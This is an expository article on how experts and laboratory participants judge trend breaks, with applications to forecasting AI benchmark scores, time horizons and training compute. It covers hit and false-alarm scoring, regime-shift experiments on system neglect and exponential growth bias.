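# Expert judgement about trend breaks in AI capability and compute forecasting

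## Trend breaks and how a forecast of one is judged

A trend break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series of measurements, rather than noise around an unchanged trend. Economists look for trend breaks in output, employment and prices. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) look for them mainly in AI models' scores on standard tests and in the amount of computation used to train the models. In both fields, forecasters usually start with a curve of past values and must judge whether it will keep its pace, speed up or flatten.

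A forecaster can err by missing a trend break that happens or by predicting one that doesn't. Forecasters who warn more readily tend to miss fewer breaks but raise more false alarms, so counting only one kind of error is a poor way to measure skill.

A judgmental forecast is one that a person makes, with or without a statistical model. *Judgmental Forecasting*, by Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock, uses the term for everything from pure opinion to small adjustments to a model's output. The forecasters may be students in a laboratory, professional economists, AI researchers or superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments).

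### Four shapes of change

One way to tell the shapes apart is to extend the old trend past the third value of a series and look at its errors on the later values.

| Shape | Series | Old trend, extended | Actual value minus old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | 10, 12, 14, 26, 28, 30 | 16, 18, 20 | +10, +10, +10 |
| Change in growth rate | 10, 12, 14, 19, 24, 29 | 16, 18, 20 | +3, +6, +9 |
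| Turning point | 10, 12, 14, 13, 11, 9 | 16, 18, 20 | −3, −7, −11 |
| Flattening of an S-curve | 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 | 73, 96, 119 | 0, −8, −24 |

If a series jumps in level and then grows at its old pace, the forecast error stays the same size, but if the growth rate changes, the error gets larger every period. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry treat a run of growing errors with the same sign as the signal that a trend has shifted. A turning point is a trend break at which growth changes sign, as when an economy enters recession.

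The S-curve is a difficult case because its growth slows without a break on any particular date. Growth falls from 23 points a period to 7, yet the old trend still gives exactly the right value at the first step past the middle. Early values also don't show where the curve will level off. Two S-curves can both start at 1 and roughly double each period at first, even if one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. The first four values are 1, 1.98, 3.88 and 7.48 with the lower ceiling, and 1, 2.00, 3.99 and 7.94 with the higher one. By the fourth value the gap is only about 6%, which ordinary measurement noise would hide.

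The table also simplifies real breaks. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, cautions that its test for rapid accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations might be more continuous.

### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Many AI quantities grow by a roughly constant percentage, which makes an ordinary plot misleading. On an ordinary axis, the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 seems to take off at the end, though its growth rate never changes. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the same series is a straight line. A real break, such as the change from doubling to quadrupling in 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128, appears as a kink. People who think in differences instead of ratios underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity becomes, an error known as exponential growth bias.

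The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If the quantity multiplies by *g* each year, the doubling time in years is log 2 divided by log *g*. Fourfold growth a year means a doubling time of six months. Halving the doubling time to three months squares the yearly factor to sixteen, so a modest-looking change in a doubling time can change the forecast greatly.

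### The quantities that AI forecasters track

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* with one equation:

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty; when they are equal, the score is 50%. The slope α_b depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI points out that when the slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot and the benchmark is likely to saturate quickly, with models bunched near the top score.

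If the slope is 1 and capability rises by one unit per period from two units below the benchmark's difficulty, the scores are 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95, which form the S-curve in the table above. The scores flatten near the top even though capability keeps rising at the same rate, so a forecaster who reads the flattening as a slowdown in AI has mistaken a break in the score for a break in capability.

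A capability index places many benchmarks on one scale to get around this. Ho and colleagues jointly estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the same method to 41 benchmarks and rescales the results. The method represents a model's ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues concede is not really true. In their data, Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

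*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of AI capability defined as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, the testing organisation METR times skilled people on its tasks, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against the common misreading that a model with a two-hour horizon works alone for two hours.

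The index and the horizon can make the same progress look quite different. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon is roughly an exponential function of their capability scale, with each additional unit multiplying the horizon by about 40. Linear growth on that scale therefore corresponds to roughly exponential growth in the horizon. Anyone who claims that a trend has broken has to say which scale they mean.

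Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" more broadly, for processing power and hardware in general, including what is needed to run a finished model. Training compute measures what goes into a model, so its trend can break without a matching break in benchmark scores, and vice versa.

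### Noticing, anticipating and forecasting what follows

Noticing a break means using some later data to decide whether the trend has changed or the latest values are noise. This is harder than it looks in hindsight. Fels (1968), in *False Warnings*, describes a news magazine that declared in June 1947, based on the index of industrial production, that a recession had officially begun in the United States. The index had shown a 7% fall from March through July, but a 1953 revision reduced this to 2%, mainly because statisticians had corrected the seasonal adjustment.

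Laboratory experiments test how well people can use noisy signals to detect a regime shift, which is a change in the hidden process that generates the data. One pattern in their answers is system neglect, a tendency to react to the latest signal while giving too little weight to how noisy signals are and how often change occurs.

Past values may contain no trace of a future break, so anticipating one requires contextual knowledge, meaning information about causes and coming events that is not in the series. *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) gives a British example. Economists could model the demand for money quite well from prices, incomes and interest rates, until the Banking Act of 1984 allowed interest on sight deposits and the relationship shifted. Forecasters could have anticipated the shift from the Act, but not from the monetary data.

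Castle and colleagues set out six conditions for forecasting a break in advance:

1. The break is predictable at all.
2. Information relevant to predicting it exists.
3. The forecaster has that information in time.
4. The forecasting model makes use of it.
5. There is a workable method for choosing the right model.
6. The forecast is accurate enough to be useful, with an honest measure of its uncertainty.

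The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami did not meet the third condition. Instruments like those already used in the Pacific could have warned of the wave once the earthquake had struck, but the Indian Ocean had none. The outlook is even worse for economics, where Castle and colleagues say they have no clear-cut example of a break that was forecast before it occurred.

Most laboratory studies of judgmental forecasting can't show how well people anticipate trend breaks because, as Onkal-Atay and colleagues observe, experimenters have mostly used constructed series without context, which removes information that might give a person an edge over a formula. Professional forecasters' records are more direct evidence. Fels (1968), in *The 1920s*, reports on six American forecasting services around the eight business-cycle peaks and troughs of 1919–29. Six months before a turn, 33% of the forecasts had the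 change of direction right; three months after it, 79% did. The 33% is probably too high, because each turn was scored only from the first month when at least one service was right. Counting the omitted forecasts as wrong would cut the six-month figure for the four peaks from 25% to 13%.

Forecasting what follows a break means judging how far a jump will take the series, or whether a new growth rate will last. A person can notice the break promptly and still get this wrong, for instance by expecting less growth than the new trend implies (trend damping). Experiments that ask people to extend a series test this skill. Expert forecasts of AI benchmarks and training compute also depend on anticipating breaks, so a miss may come from an unforeseen break or a misjudged pace, and the final number alone is not enough to tell which.

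### The simple rivals

Human judgement can be compared with two mechanical forecasts. The no-change forecast repeats the latest value, and trend extrapolation continues the recent growth rate. When the first three series in the table reach 14, the no-change forecast is 14 and trend extrapolation gives 16. If growth speeds up and the next value is 19, both are too low, but extrapolation is closer. If the series turns and the next value is 13, the no-change forecast is closer. Neither method needs expertise, so an expert who cannot beat the better of the two over many cases has added nothing to accuracy.

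Trend extrapolation still requires choosing which data count as recent. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% time horizon doubled every 196 days when fitted from 2019 and every 89 days when fitted from 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 and the faster one by about 17. A fair comparison requires choosing the fitting period before the outcome is known, because otherwise the scorer can pick whichever trend line makes the expert look good or bad.

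### Hits, misses and false alarms

For a yes-or-no forecast of a break there are four possible results.

| | A break came | No break came |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast a break** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Forecast no break** | Miss | Correct continuation |

The hit rate is the share of real breaks that the forecaster predicted. The false-alarm rate is the share of series without a break for which the forecaster predicted one. Suppose that 20 of 140 series break, and that a forecaster has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. The forecaster predicts 18 of the breaks and misses 2, but also raises 60 false alarms, so only 18 of the 78 warnings (23%) are right. Someone who never predicted a break would be right about 120 of the 140 series but would miss all 20 breaks.

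Scoring only the series that broke leaves out the series that didn't, and with them any penalty for false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. An ideal forecaster knew everything about each outcome that anyone could know in advance. An "extremist" added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecaster's forecasts, a large bias given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the ideal forecaster.

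An expert who predicted the last crash may be someone who always predicts a crash. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts to support the claim that accurately predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Forecasters also have a reason to exaggerate if they know that only disasters will bring them an audience. The remedy in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) is to sort forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. For example, an evaluator would gather every case in which someone gave a 30% chance of a break and check whether a break occurred in about 30% of them.

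Forecasts can pass that check, which statisticians call calibration, and still fail to show when an event is more likely. Lahiri and Wang (2019), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, studied the probabilities that American professional forecasters gave to a fall in real GDP between 1968 and 2004. GDP fell in 14% of the quarters. The forecasts for four quarters ahead passed the calibration tests, but the average probability was 18% both for quarters in which GDP fell and for those in which it did not. Forecasting 14% every time would have given a slightly smaller squared error. For the current quarter, the averages were 56% and 14%, and the squared error was 36% lower than that of the constant 14% forecast. The constant forecast had an advantage, since nobody in 1968 knew what the average over the next 35 years would be.

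The table also depends on what counts as a break. In 1962 one American business publication forecast a peak continuously for thirteen months. Its forecasts were confident enough to have scored 80 to 100 points out of 100 on Fels's scale if a peak had occurred. No peak occurred, but the economy did pause, as it had in the other false warnings Fels collected. He thought such pauses were hard to distinguish from turning points at the time. If the rules had counted a pause as a break, the same forecasts would have been hits. The rules therefore have to specify how large and how long a change must be to count as a break before the forecasts are made.

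## Experiments on detecting a change

O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1993) found that people forecast significantly worse than simple statistical models on ten series that contained five kinds of discontinuity and had either low or high random noise. This counts against an argument that is often made, that human judgement should do best when circumstances change dramatically because a statistical model fitted to the old pattern stops being relevant.

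Weichselbaumer (2025) adds in *Wisdom of crowds and forecasting time series subject to structural breaks* that the forecasters were 17 students at the University of Hawaii, who knew that the series might change. Each series had four segments.

| Segment | What happened | The students' percentage errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The students saw past values | No forecasts |
| 1 | The students began to forecast | Lowest |
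| 2 | The series changed | Highest |
| 3 | The series settled down | Between the other two |

The models beat the people in segments 2 and 3. The people's loss in segment 3 is more surprising because the series had stopped changing by then, so they only had to catch up with it. A formula that gives weight to recent values does this automatically.

O'Connor and colleagues thought people were changing their forecasts in response to random fluctuations, especially in the noisier series. According to Weichselbaumer, the students also tended to mistake the break for noise and expected the series to return to its earlier level. One person can easily make both mistakes by reacting only to the size of the latest movement. A movement of five units may be a break in a calm series but a random fluctuation in a noisy one, so this person will react too quickly in the noisy series and too slowly in the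 calm one.

The experiment was small, with 17 students and ten series, so its overall result is more trustworthy than finer comparisons, such as the finding that abrupt and gradual changes were equally hard to forecast.

The experiment doesn't refute the part of the old argument that rests on experts' knowledge of events outside the series. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies and concluded that experts' knowledge helps mainly when it concerns recent or coming changes that the series doesn't yet reflect, such as a company's decision to stop marketing a product. Nobody can have such knowledge about an artificial series. O'Connor and colleagues showed that people's general ability to spot a break in a graph doesn't make up for its absence.

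Noise seems to cause much of the difficulty in detecting a change. Armstrong and Collopy describe a 1992 experiment in which people revised statistical forecasts of simulated series. The revisions brought some gains in accuracy when noise was low, especially if the past values contained a step. A clean step is easy to see, and a formula that averages past values may be slow to follow it.

The belief in human superiority may have lasted because few people had checked it. In the survey *Expert Opinions About Extrapolation and the Mystery of the Overlooked Discontinuities*, 49 forecasting experts agreed strongly that discontinuities should influence the choice of extrapolation method, although the research literature had largely ignored the topic.

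### Rising, falling and temporary changes

The Hawaii students made larger errors on falling series than on rising ones. *Going up–going down* (O'Connor, Remus and Griggs, 1997) followed this up with a controlled experiment on the direction of a series and on changes of trend. Its abstract reports that people had significant difficulty with falling series and behaved as if they expected the series to reverse, a tendency that was significantly weaker for rising series.

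Suppose a series runs 30, 28, 26. Trend extrapolation gives 24. A forecast of 25 damps the trend but keeps its direction, while a forecast of 27 predicts a turning point. *Bars, lines and points* (Reimers and Harvey, 2023) cites the 1997 experiment as evidence of trend damping, but expecting a reversal goes further than damping. A forecaster who habitually expects falling series to reverse raises a false alarm whenever the fall continues and scores a hit whenever the series turns. If an evaluator scored only the series that turned, this habit would look like skill at predicting troughs. AI forecasters mostly follow rising series, for which the experiment found a weaker tendency to expect reversals.

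Whether a small reaction is a mistake depends on the kind of change. In *Predicting in shock*, Durbach and Montibeller (2018) asked people to forecast monthly series with extreme but temporary falls. The participants' forecasts for the next month, and the ranges they gave for the coming year, moved much less than the series had fallen. Weichselbaumer reports that the participants were 96 students and that only 10% of their forecasts after the fall were at or below the level the series had fallen to.

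Most of the students correctly expected a quick recovery but underestimated its size. In the Hawaii experiment, the same expectation of a return to the old level added to the errors. People often can't tell from a series alone which kind of change has happened, so it is hard to say how strongly a sensible person should have reacted. Measuring overreaction and underreaction properly requires a task with a computable right answer.

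### The regime-shift task

Massey and Wu (2005) used a task of this kind in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. They introduce it with a false alarm at Xerox and a missed break at the bicycle maker Schwinn. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese semiconductor makers moving resources to an X-ray-based manufacturing method, took this for a fundamental shift in the technology and reallocated significant resources of its own, but the shift didn't come. In the late 1970s Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market as a result. Massey and Wu warn against reading much into such cases, because nobody knows what probability either company should have given to a change on the evidence it had.

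In the laboratory version, a computer draws coloured balls from one of two bins. It starts with the red bin, which holds mostly red balls. Before each draw, it switches with a fixed probability, *q*, to the blue bin, which holds mostly blue balls, and it never switches back. The participant sees the balls but not the bin and must judge whether the switch has happened. The bin is the hidden regime, the balls are the noisy signals, and *q* is the transition probability.

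A blue ball is stronger evidence of a switch when the bins differ more. It is only weak evidence if the red bin is 60% red and the blue bin is 40% red, but strong evidence if the proportions are 90% and 10%. Massey and Wu measure this difference by the ratio of the two proportions, *d*, which they call diagnosticity. It is 60/40 = 1.5 for the first pair of bins and 90/10 = 9 for the second.

The correct probability follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *p* be the probability, after the balls seen so far, that the computer has already switched. Before the next ball the computer gets another chance to switch, so the probability rises to

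prior = p + (1 − p)q

If the ball is blue, the odds of a switch are multiplied by *d*:

new odds = d × prior / (1 − prior)

If the ball is red, the odds are divided by *d*. The probability is then the odds divided by one plus the odds. This becomes the new *p*, and the calculation repeats with the next ball.

*p* starts at 0 because the computer always begins with the red bin. The next table shows how *p* changes over two blue balls in a row under very different conditions.

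| | Stable and noisy | Unstable and precise |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probability, q | 1% | 10% |
| Diagnosticity, d | 1.5 | 9 |
| Odds of a switch before the first ball | 1 to 99 | 1 to 9 |
| Odds after one blue ball | 1.5 to 99 | 9 to 9 |
| Probability after one blue ball | 1.5% | 50% |
| Probability after two blue balls | 3.7% | 92% |

Suppose someone sees one blue ball and answers 20% in both conditions. In the stable and noisy condition, that answer is 18.5 percentage points too high, which is an overreaction. In the unstable and precise condition, it is 30 points too low, which is an underreaction. The errors point in opposite directions because only the correct answer changed between the conditions.

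Massey and Wu call this system neglect, where the "system" is everything that generates the signals, here *q* and *d*. They predicted that people would overreact most when conditions were stable and signals were noisy, and underreact most when conditions were unstable and signals were precise.

The probability that the system has switched depends on both *q*, the chance of a switch before each draw, and *d*, how strongly a ball's color indicates the system's current state. *Understanding Under- and Over-Reaction* (Massey and Wu, 2003) gives the example of a red ball followed by two blue ones. With *q* at 2% and *d* at 1.5, the probability of a switch is about 10%. For the same three balls, raising only *d* to 9 lifts it to 67%, raising only *q* to 20% lifts it to just over 60%, and raising both lifts it to 97%.

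The idea comes from earlier work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on how people weigh evidence. Suppose you have to say whether a coin is biased 70% towards heads or 70% towards tails. Under Bayes' rule, the odds depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails. Four heads in five tosses gives a difference of 3 and odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of heads, while 32 heads in 60 gives a difference of 4 and odds of about 30 to 1. The shorter run still looks more convincing, because people give too much weight to how striking a sample looks and too little to how reliable it is.

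Massey and Wu think people neglect *q* and *d* in the regime-shift task because these stay in the background, while the balls are striking because they keep changing. Their hypothesis concerns only the difference between conditions, so it would still hold if people underreacted in every condition, as long as they underreacted most when the environment was unstable and the signals were precise.

### Three tests of system neglect

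In Massey and Wu's first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched 18 sequences of ten balls. The median participant had taken three university classes in mathematics or statistics. The values of *q* and the contents of both bins stayed on the screen. After each ball, participants entered the probability that the computer had switched, and they earned more the closer their estimates were to the truth. They made $11.62 on average, compared with $14.23 for someone who followed Bayes' rule.

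Massey and Wu measured how far participants moved their estimates after each blue ball. They compared this with the move Bayes' rule implied from each person's own previous answer, so that an early mistake would not count against the person again. The median move was 8.4 percentage points, compared with 15.8 under Bayes' rule. In the most unstable and precise condition, participants moved by 11.6 points instead of 23.1, and in the most stable and noisy one, by 2.2 points instead of 5.6.

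So the typical participant underreacted at both extremes, but by much more in the unstable and precise condition, as the hypothesis predicts. The medians showed underreaction in 11 of the 12 combinations of *q* and *d*. In the earlier 2003 account, the means showed overreaction in six combinations and underreaction in the other six, with the largest overreaction where the system was most stable and noisy. Medians and means both support the predicted difference between conditions, but they differ on whether people overreact at all when they state probabilities, probably because a few large jumps can raise a mean without moving the median.

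Random error could produce a similar pattern, because careless answers will mostly be too low when the right answer is close to 100% and too high when it is close to 0%. Massey and Wu therefore ran another experiment with 32 undergraduates, using sequences of six balls chosen so that the right answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%.

For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones give a probability of 41% when *q* is 5% and *d* is 1.5. The order red, red, blue, red, blue, red also gives about 41% when *q* is 15% and *d* is 4. Only the first sequence, which ends with three blue balls, looks like a change, but change is unlikely in its system and quite likely in the other. If random error were the only cause, people should have reacted alike to both. Instead they gave higher probabilities when the balls suggested a change and lower ones when the system did. Massey and Wu compared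 the conditions in pairs and found the predicted order in 23 of 27 cases. For 29 of the 32 participants, most of the comparisons went the predicted way.

In the last experiment, fifty students predicted the colour of the next ball instead of stating probabilities, and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. They were right 64% of the time, while following Bayes' rule would have made them right 69% of the time. They also changed their predictions too often, 16.1% of the time compared with 11.3% under Bayes' rule. So they overreacted on average, although similar people had mostly underreacted when stating probabilities.

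Massey and Wu suggest that people who give a probability start from their previous answer and adjust it too little. A person choosing between red and blue can't make a small adjustment. If Massey and Wu are right, the form of the question affects whether people seem to react too slowly or too hastily, so a finding that people "underreact to change" means little unless the reader knows which question they answered.

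A participant in this experiment should predict blue once the chance that the next ball comes from the blue bin passes 50%. Massey and Wu calculated what that chance was when people first predicted blue. It averaged 11% in the most stable and noisy condition and 90% in the most unstable and precise one.

In the stable and noisy condition, with *q* at 2.5% and *d* at 1.5, the recursion puts the chance at 11% after two blue balls at the start and above 50% only after seven in a row. People were abandoning the red bin on very weak evidence. The 90% figure overstates the opposite mistake. With *q* at 20% and *d* at 9, a single blue ball early in the sequence raises the chance from about 20% to between 75% and 78%, so even a perfect participant would normally make the first blue prediction well above the 50% mark. People still waited longer than they should have, but the excess is nearer 15 points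 than 40.

To measure the neglect, Massey and Wu fitted a version of Bayes' rule that replaces *q* with α*q* and *d* with *d* raised to the power β. For someone who followed Bayes' rule exactly, α and β would equal 1 in every condition. Applying Massey and Wu's estimates of α and β to *q* and *d* gives the values that the participants acted on.

| Task | q as stated | q as acted on | d as stated | d as acted on |
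|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a probability | 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 3%, 6%, 7%, 10% | 1.5, 3, 9 | 2.1, 2.8, 5.6 |
| State a probability, right answers matched | 5%, 10%, 15% | 6%, 8%, 8% | 1.5, 2.33, 4 | 2.0, 2.6, 2.6 |
| Predict the next ball | 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 8%, 11%, 12%, 14% | 1.5, 3, 9 | 3.3, 2.7, 3.0 |

In the first experiment, a tenfold difference in *q* had about the effect that a threefold difference should have. When people predicted the next ball, they gave a blue ball about the same weight whether the bins were split 60/40 or 90/10. Massey and Wu advise caution in comparing estimates between experiments because the tasks differed, but the compression appears in all three. In the first experiment, it was stronger in the early trials but persisted in later ones, even though participants learned after every sequence whether and when the computer had switched.

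### From coloured balls to time series

A forecaster of AI benchmarks sees a series of numbers and has to predict the next one. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) studied system neglect in a setting closer to this, a laboratory experiment on forecasting from time-series data. They examined how people respond to a forecast error, the gap between their last forecast and what then happened. According to their abstract, forecasters overreacted to errors in relatively stable environments and underreacted to them in relatively unstable ones.

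A standard way to update a forecast shows why the environment matters. The forecaster moves the old forecast part of the way towards the new value:

new forecast = old forecast + a × forecast error

The best value of *a* depends on how much of an error is likely to last. Suppose the underlying level of a series drifts at random, and each observation also contains noise that vanishes by the next period. If a typical drift is a tenth as large as the noise, most of any error is noise, and the best value of *a* is about 0.1. If the two are equally large, it is about 0.6. A forecaster who used 0.35 for both series would react too much to noise in the stable one and too little to real changes in the unstable one. For example, if the old forecast was 100 and the new value is 120, this forecaster would answer 107 for both series, when the best answers are 102 and 112.

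Kremer and colleagues also found that these errors reduced accuracy more in stable environments than in unstable ones. So for someone watching a trend that rarely breaks, reading breaks into noise hurt accuracy more than missing real breaks. This agrees with what O'Connor and colleagues saw in their noisier series. But the experiment measured forecasting accuracy, and the decisions people base on a forecast can make one kind of error much more harmful than the other, so false alarms may not always be worse than misses.

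### A replication and its reviewers

Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, repeated the coloured-ball task with people in a brain scanner. The thirty participants in the change-detection experiment saw sequences of ten balls, with *q* at 1%, 5% or 10% and *d* at 1.5, 3 or 9, and knew both values at the start of each sequence. As in Massey and Wu's first two experiments, they received no feedback about the switch or their earnings during a sequence. The pattern of overreaction and underreaction was also the same.

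Another 60 people took part in two control experiments for the brain scans. Half of them judged which bin the balls came from when no switch was possible, and the other half typed in numbers shown on the screen. The replication of system neglect in change detection is therefore based on 30 people. It is also not fully independent, because George Wu co-wrote both the original study and this one.

Wang and colleagues found that differences between people in sensitivity to *d* corresponded to activity in a network of frontal and parietal areas, and differences in sensitivity to *q* to activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. This suggests that someone might handle one part of the system well and the other badly. The brain data add little about how accurately people notice a break, because the probabilities they typed in measure that more directly.

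The journal *eLife* published the reviewers' comments alongside the final version, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*. One reviewer accepted that people distinguish too little between conditions but doubted that the study had identified why. People are notoriously bad at reasoning with numerical probabilities, so they might have used *q* and *d* better if they had received them in another form. The reviewer also listed other explanations that would produce much the same data:

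- Some participants may have ignored the stated values completely, while others used them.
- Participants may have mixed each stated value with the average over the whole experiment. The fitted model implies that they treated transition probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10% as about 3.7%, 5.2% and 6.9%.
- They may have formed accurate beliefs but reported them too close to 50%.
- They may have given too little weight to extreme probabilities, and so to the evidence in the most precise condition.

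Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had already dealt with several such possibilities. The reply is convincing for the reporting bias, because shading every stated probability towards 50% would not produce the results of the experiment with matched right answers, and the students who predicted colours stated no probabilities.

The reply is weaker against the possibility that participants mix each value with the average. Neither matching the right answers nor having participants choose a colour stops them from treating a *q* of 15% as 8%. The reviewer suggested comparing experiments with different average values, since the distortion should then move with the average. The journal judged that the design could not fully separate these mechanisms, although the earlier work partly eased the concern.

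How to correct the error depends on why people make it. Reminding people of *q* and *d* should help if they overlook them, but it may change nothing if they have read the numbers, don't quite trust them and rely on what they have seen elsewhere. Relying on experience can be sensible outside the laboratory, where the stated chance of a change is itself an estimate.

### Differences from a real trend

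The people in the coloured-ball experiments knew the exact values of *q* and *d*, what the new regime would look like, that at most one change would occur, and that it could go only one way. No AI forecaster knows these things. Massey and Wu acknowledge that decision makers usually don't know the parameters, and they say that how people work them out needs separate research.

Suppose two forecasters agree that a surprising benchmark score is three times as likely if the trend has broken as if it hasn't. One thinks that trends of this kind break in 1% of periods and the other thinks 10%. By Bayes' rule, the first should then put the probability of a break at 3% and the second at 25%. These differ by a factor of about eight, although both forecasters have the same evidence and neither has neglected anything. To call one of them too slow or the other too hasty, an observer would have to know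 how often such trends really break, and nobody knows that precisely when the series is short and has few past breaks.

The break itself is also simpler in the laboratory. The computer switches bins all at once, so the first ball after the change is as informative as any later one. When an S-curve flattens, the evidence arrives gradually. The first value past the middle can still lie exactly on the old trend and carry no information about the slowdown, so a forecaster who notices nothing at that point has not underreacted. Later values fall further and further below the old trend, as if *d* started at 1 and grew.

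Massey and Wu paid people equally for avoiding either error. They point out that changing course costs a business money, which can give it a reason to react slowly. People also have interests in the answer, so a retailer with shops may be slower than an online rival to accept that customers are moving online. Outside the laboratory, a slow reaction can come from these costs or motives as well as from neglect of the system, and the experiments can't separate these causes. The participants were mostly students, so professionals may behave differently.

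Despite these limits, the experiments are good evidence about how well people notice change. People adjusted too little to how noisy the signals were and how often change occurred, even with exact information and a simple task. The task is harder when they must also estimate the noise and the frequency of change, and it would be optimistic to assume that they do better then without some other source of information.

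The experiments give participants no information they could use to anticipate a break, as opposed to detecting one after it happens. When *q* is 20%, there is an 89% chance that the computer will switch within ten draws. A participant can therefore be nearly sure that a switch will come, but can't tell when, because the chance of switching is the same 20% before each draw. Before the first ball is drawn, even the most talented participant can't give a better forecast than *q*.

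Weichselbaumer's own experiment has the same limit. He asked 71 people to forecast 12 artificial series. In the series with breaks, the first break came in period 16, when he multiplied or divided the previous value by a number between 1.5 and 3. As a group, the participants struggled to predict either the direction or the size of the breaks. But the values up to period 15 contained no sign of the coming break, so the result provides almost no evidence about how well people foresee breaks with visible causes, such as Britain's Banking Act of 1984.

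## Experiments on extending steep growth

A person's forecast can imply a slowdown that they don't expect. If someone expects a quantity to keep doubling every year but underestimates how large that will make it, their forecast will fall below the trend and look like a slowdown on a graph.

In the classic 1975 experiment on extending steep growth, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed psychology students at Penn State a pollution index for 1970 to 1974 and asked for an intuitive prediction for 1979. The values were 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, each about 2.7 times the one before. At that rate, the index would pass 22,000 in 1979. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it (about 2,200 for this index).

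A simple formula describes how people continued such series. According to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, if a series grows as e^(bx), where x counts the periods, people act as if its growth factor were

αe^(βb)

instead of e^b. They found α to be 1 or a little more and β typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person multiplies the index by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and reaches about 400 in 1979. Someone who just adds the latest yearly rise of 93 five times reaches 613. Both answers are tiny compared with 22,000, so it is hard to tell whether a person is thinking in ratios that are too small or in plain differences.

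Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, favour the explanation that people think in differences. In March 2020 they asked Americans to estimate the country's coronavirus case count on each of the past five days. The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. The participants were estimating the recent past, so forecasters may misjudge a trend before they start to extend it.

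A longer history doesn't seem to help, since Wagenaar and Timmers found that extra data points did not improve people's extrapolations.

### Changing the question

In March 2020, Schonger and Sele described the same epidemic in different words to 459 students at Swiss universities (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). It started with 974 cases and grew by 26% a day, or doubled every three days. Some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. None of them studied science or engineering, and they were told not to use calculators.

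| Growth stated as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 21% |

An epidemic that grows from 974 to 15,000 cases in 30 days is growing by about 9.5% a day, and at that rate it would take 76 days to go from 974 to a million. The median answer from students asked for the time was 30 days. If students had held a fixed belief about the growth rate, their times would have been too long as well, so much of the underestimate came from the form of the question.

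The bias was also smaller when growth was slower. At 9% a day, the correct answer was about 13,000 cases and the students' median answer was 5,000, too low by a factor of 2.6. At 26% a day, the median answer was too low by a factor of about 67.

Most of the students knew about the bias. When Schonger and Sele asked those who had estimated case numbers about other people's answers, more than 80% said those answers would be too low, but their own were too low as well.

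Lammers and colleagues had more success with a short warning that many people forget how the spread speeds up. But the warning also included the fact that cases were doubling every three days, which the comparison group did not see, so the improvement may have come from that information alone.

In another of their studies, all participants knew that cases doubled every three days and had to estimate the number of cases 15 days ahead. Those who worked through the period in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated the final number directly. Working in steps turns a hard intuitive judgement into five easy multiplications.

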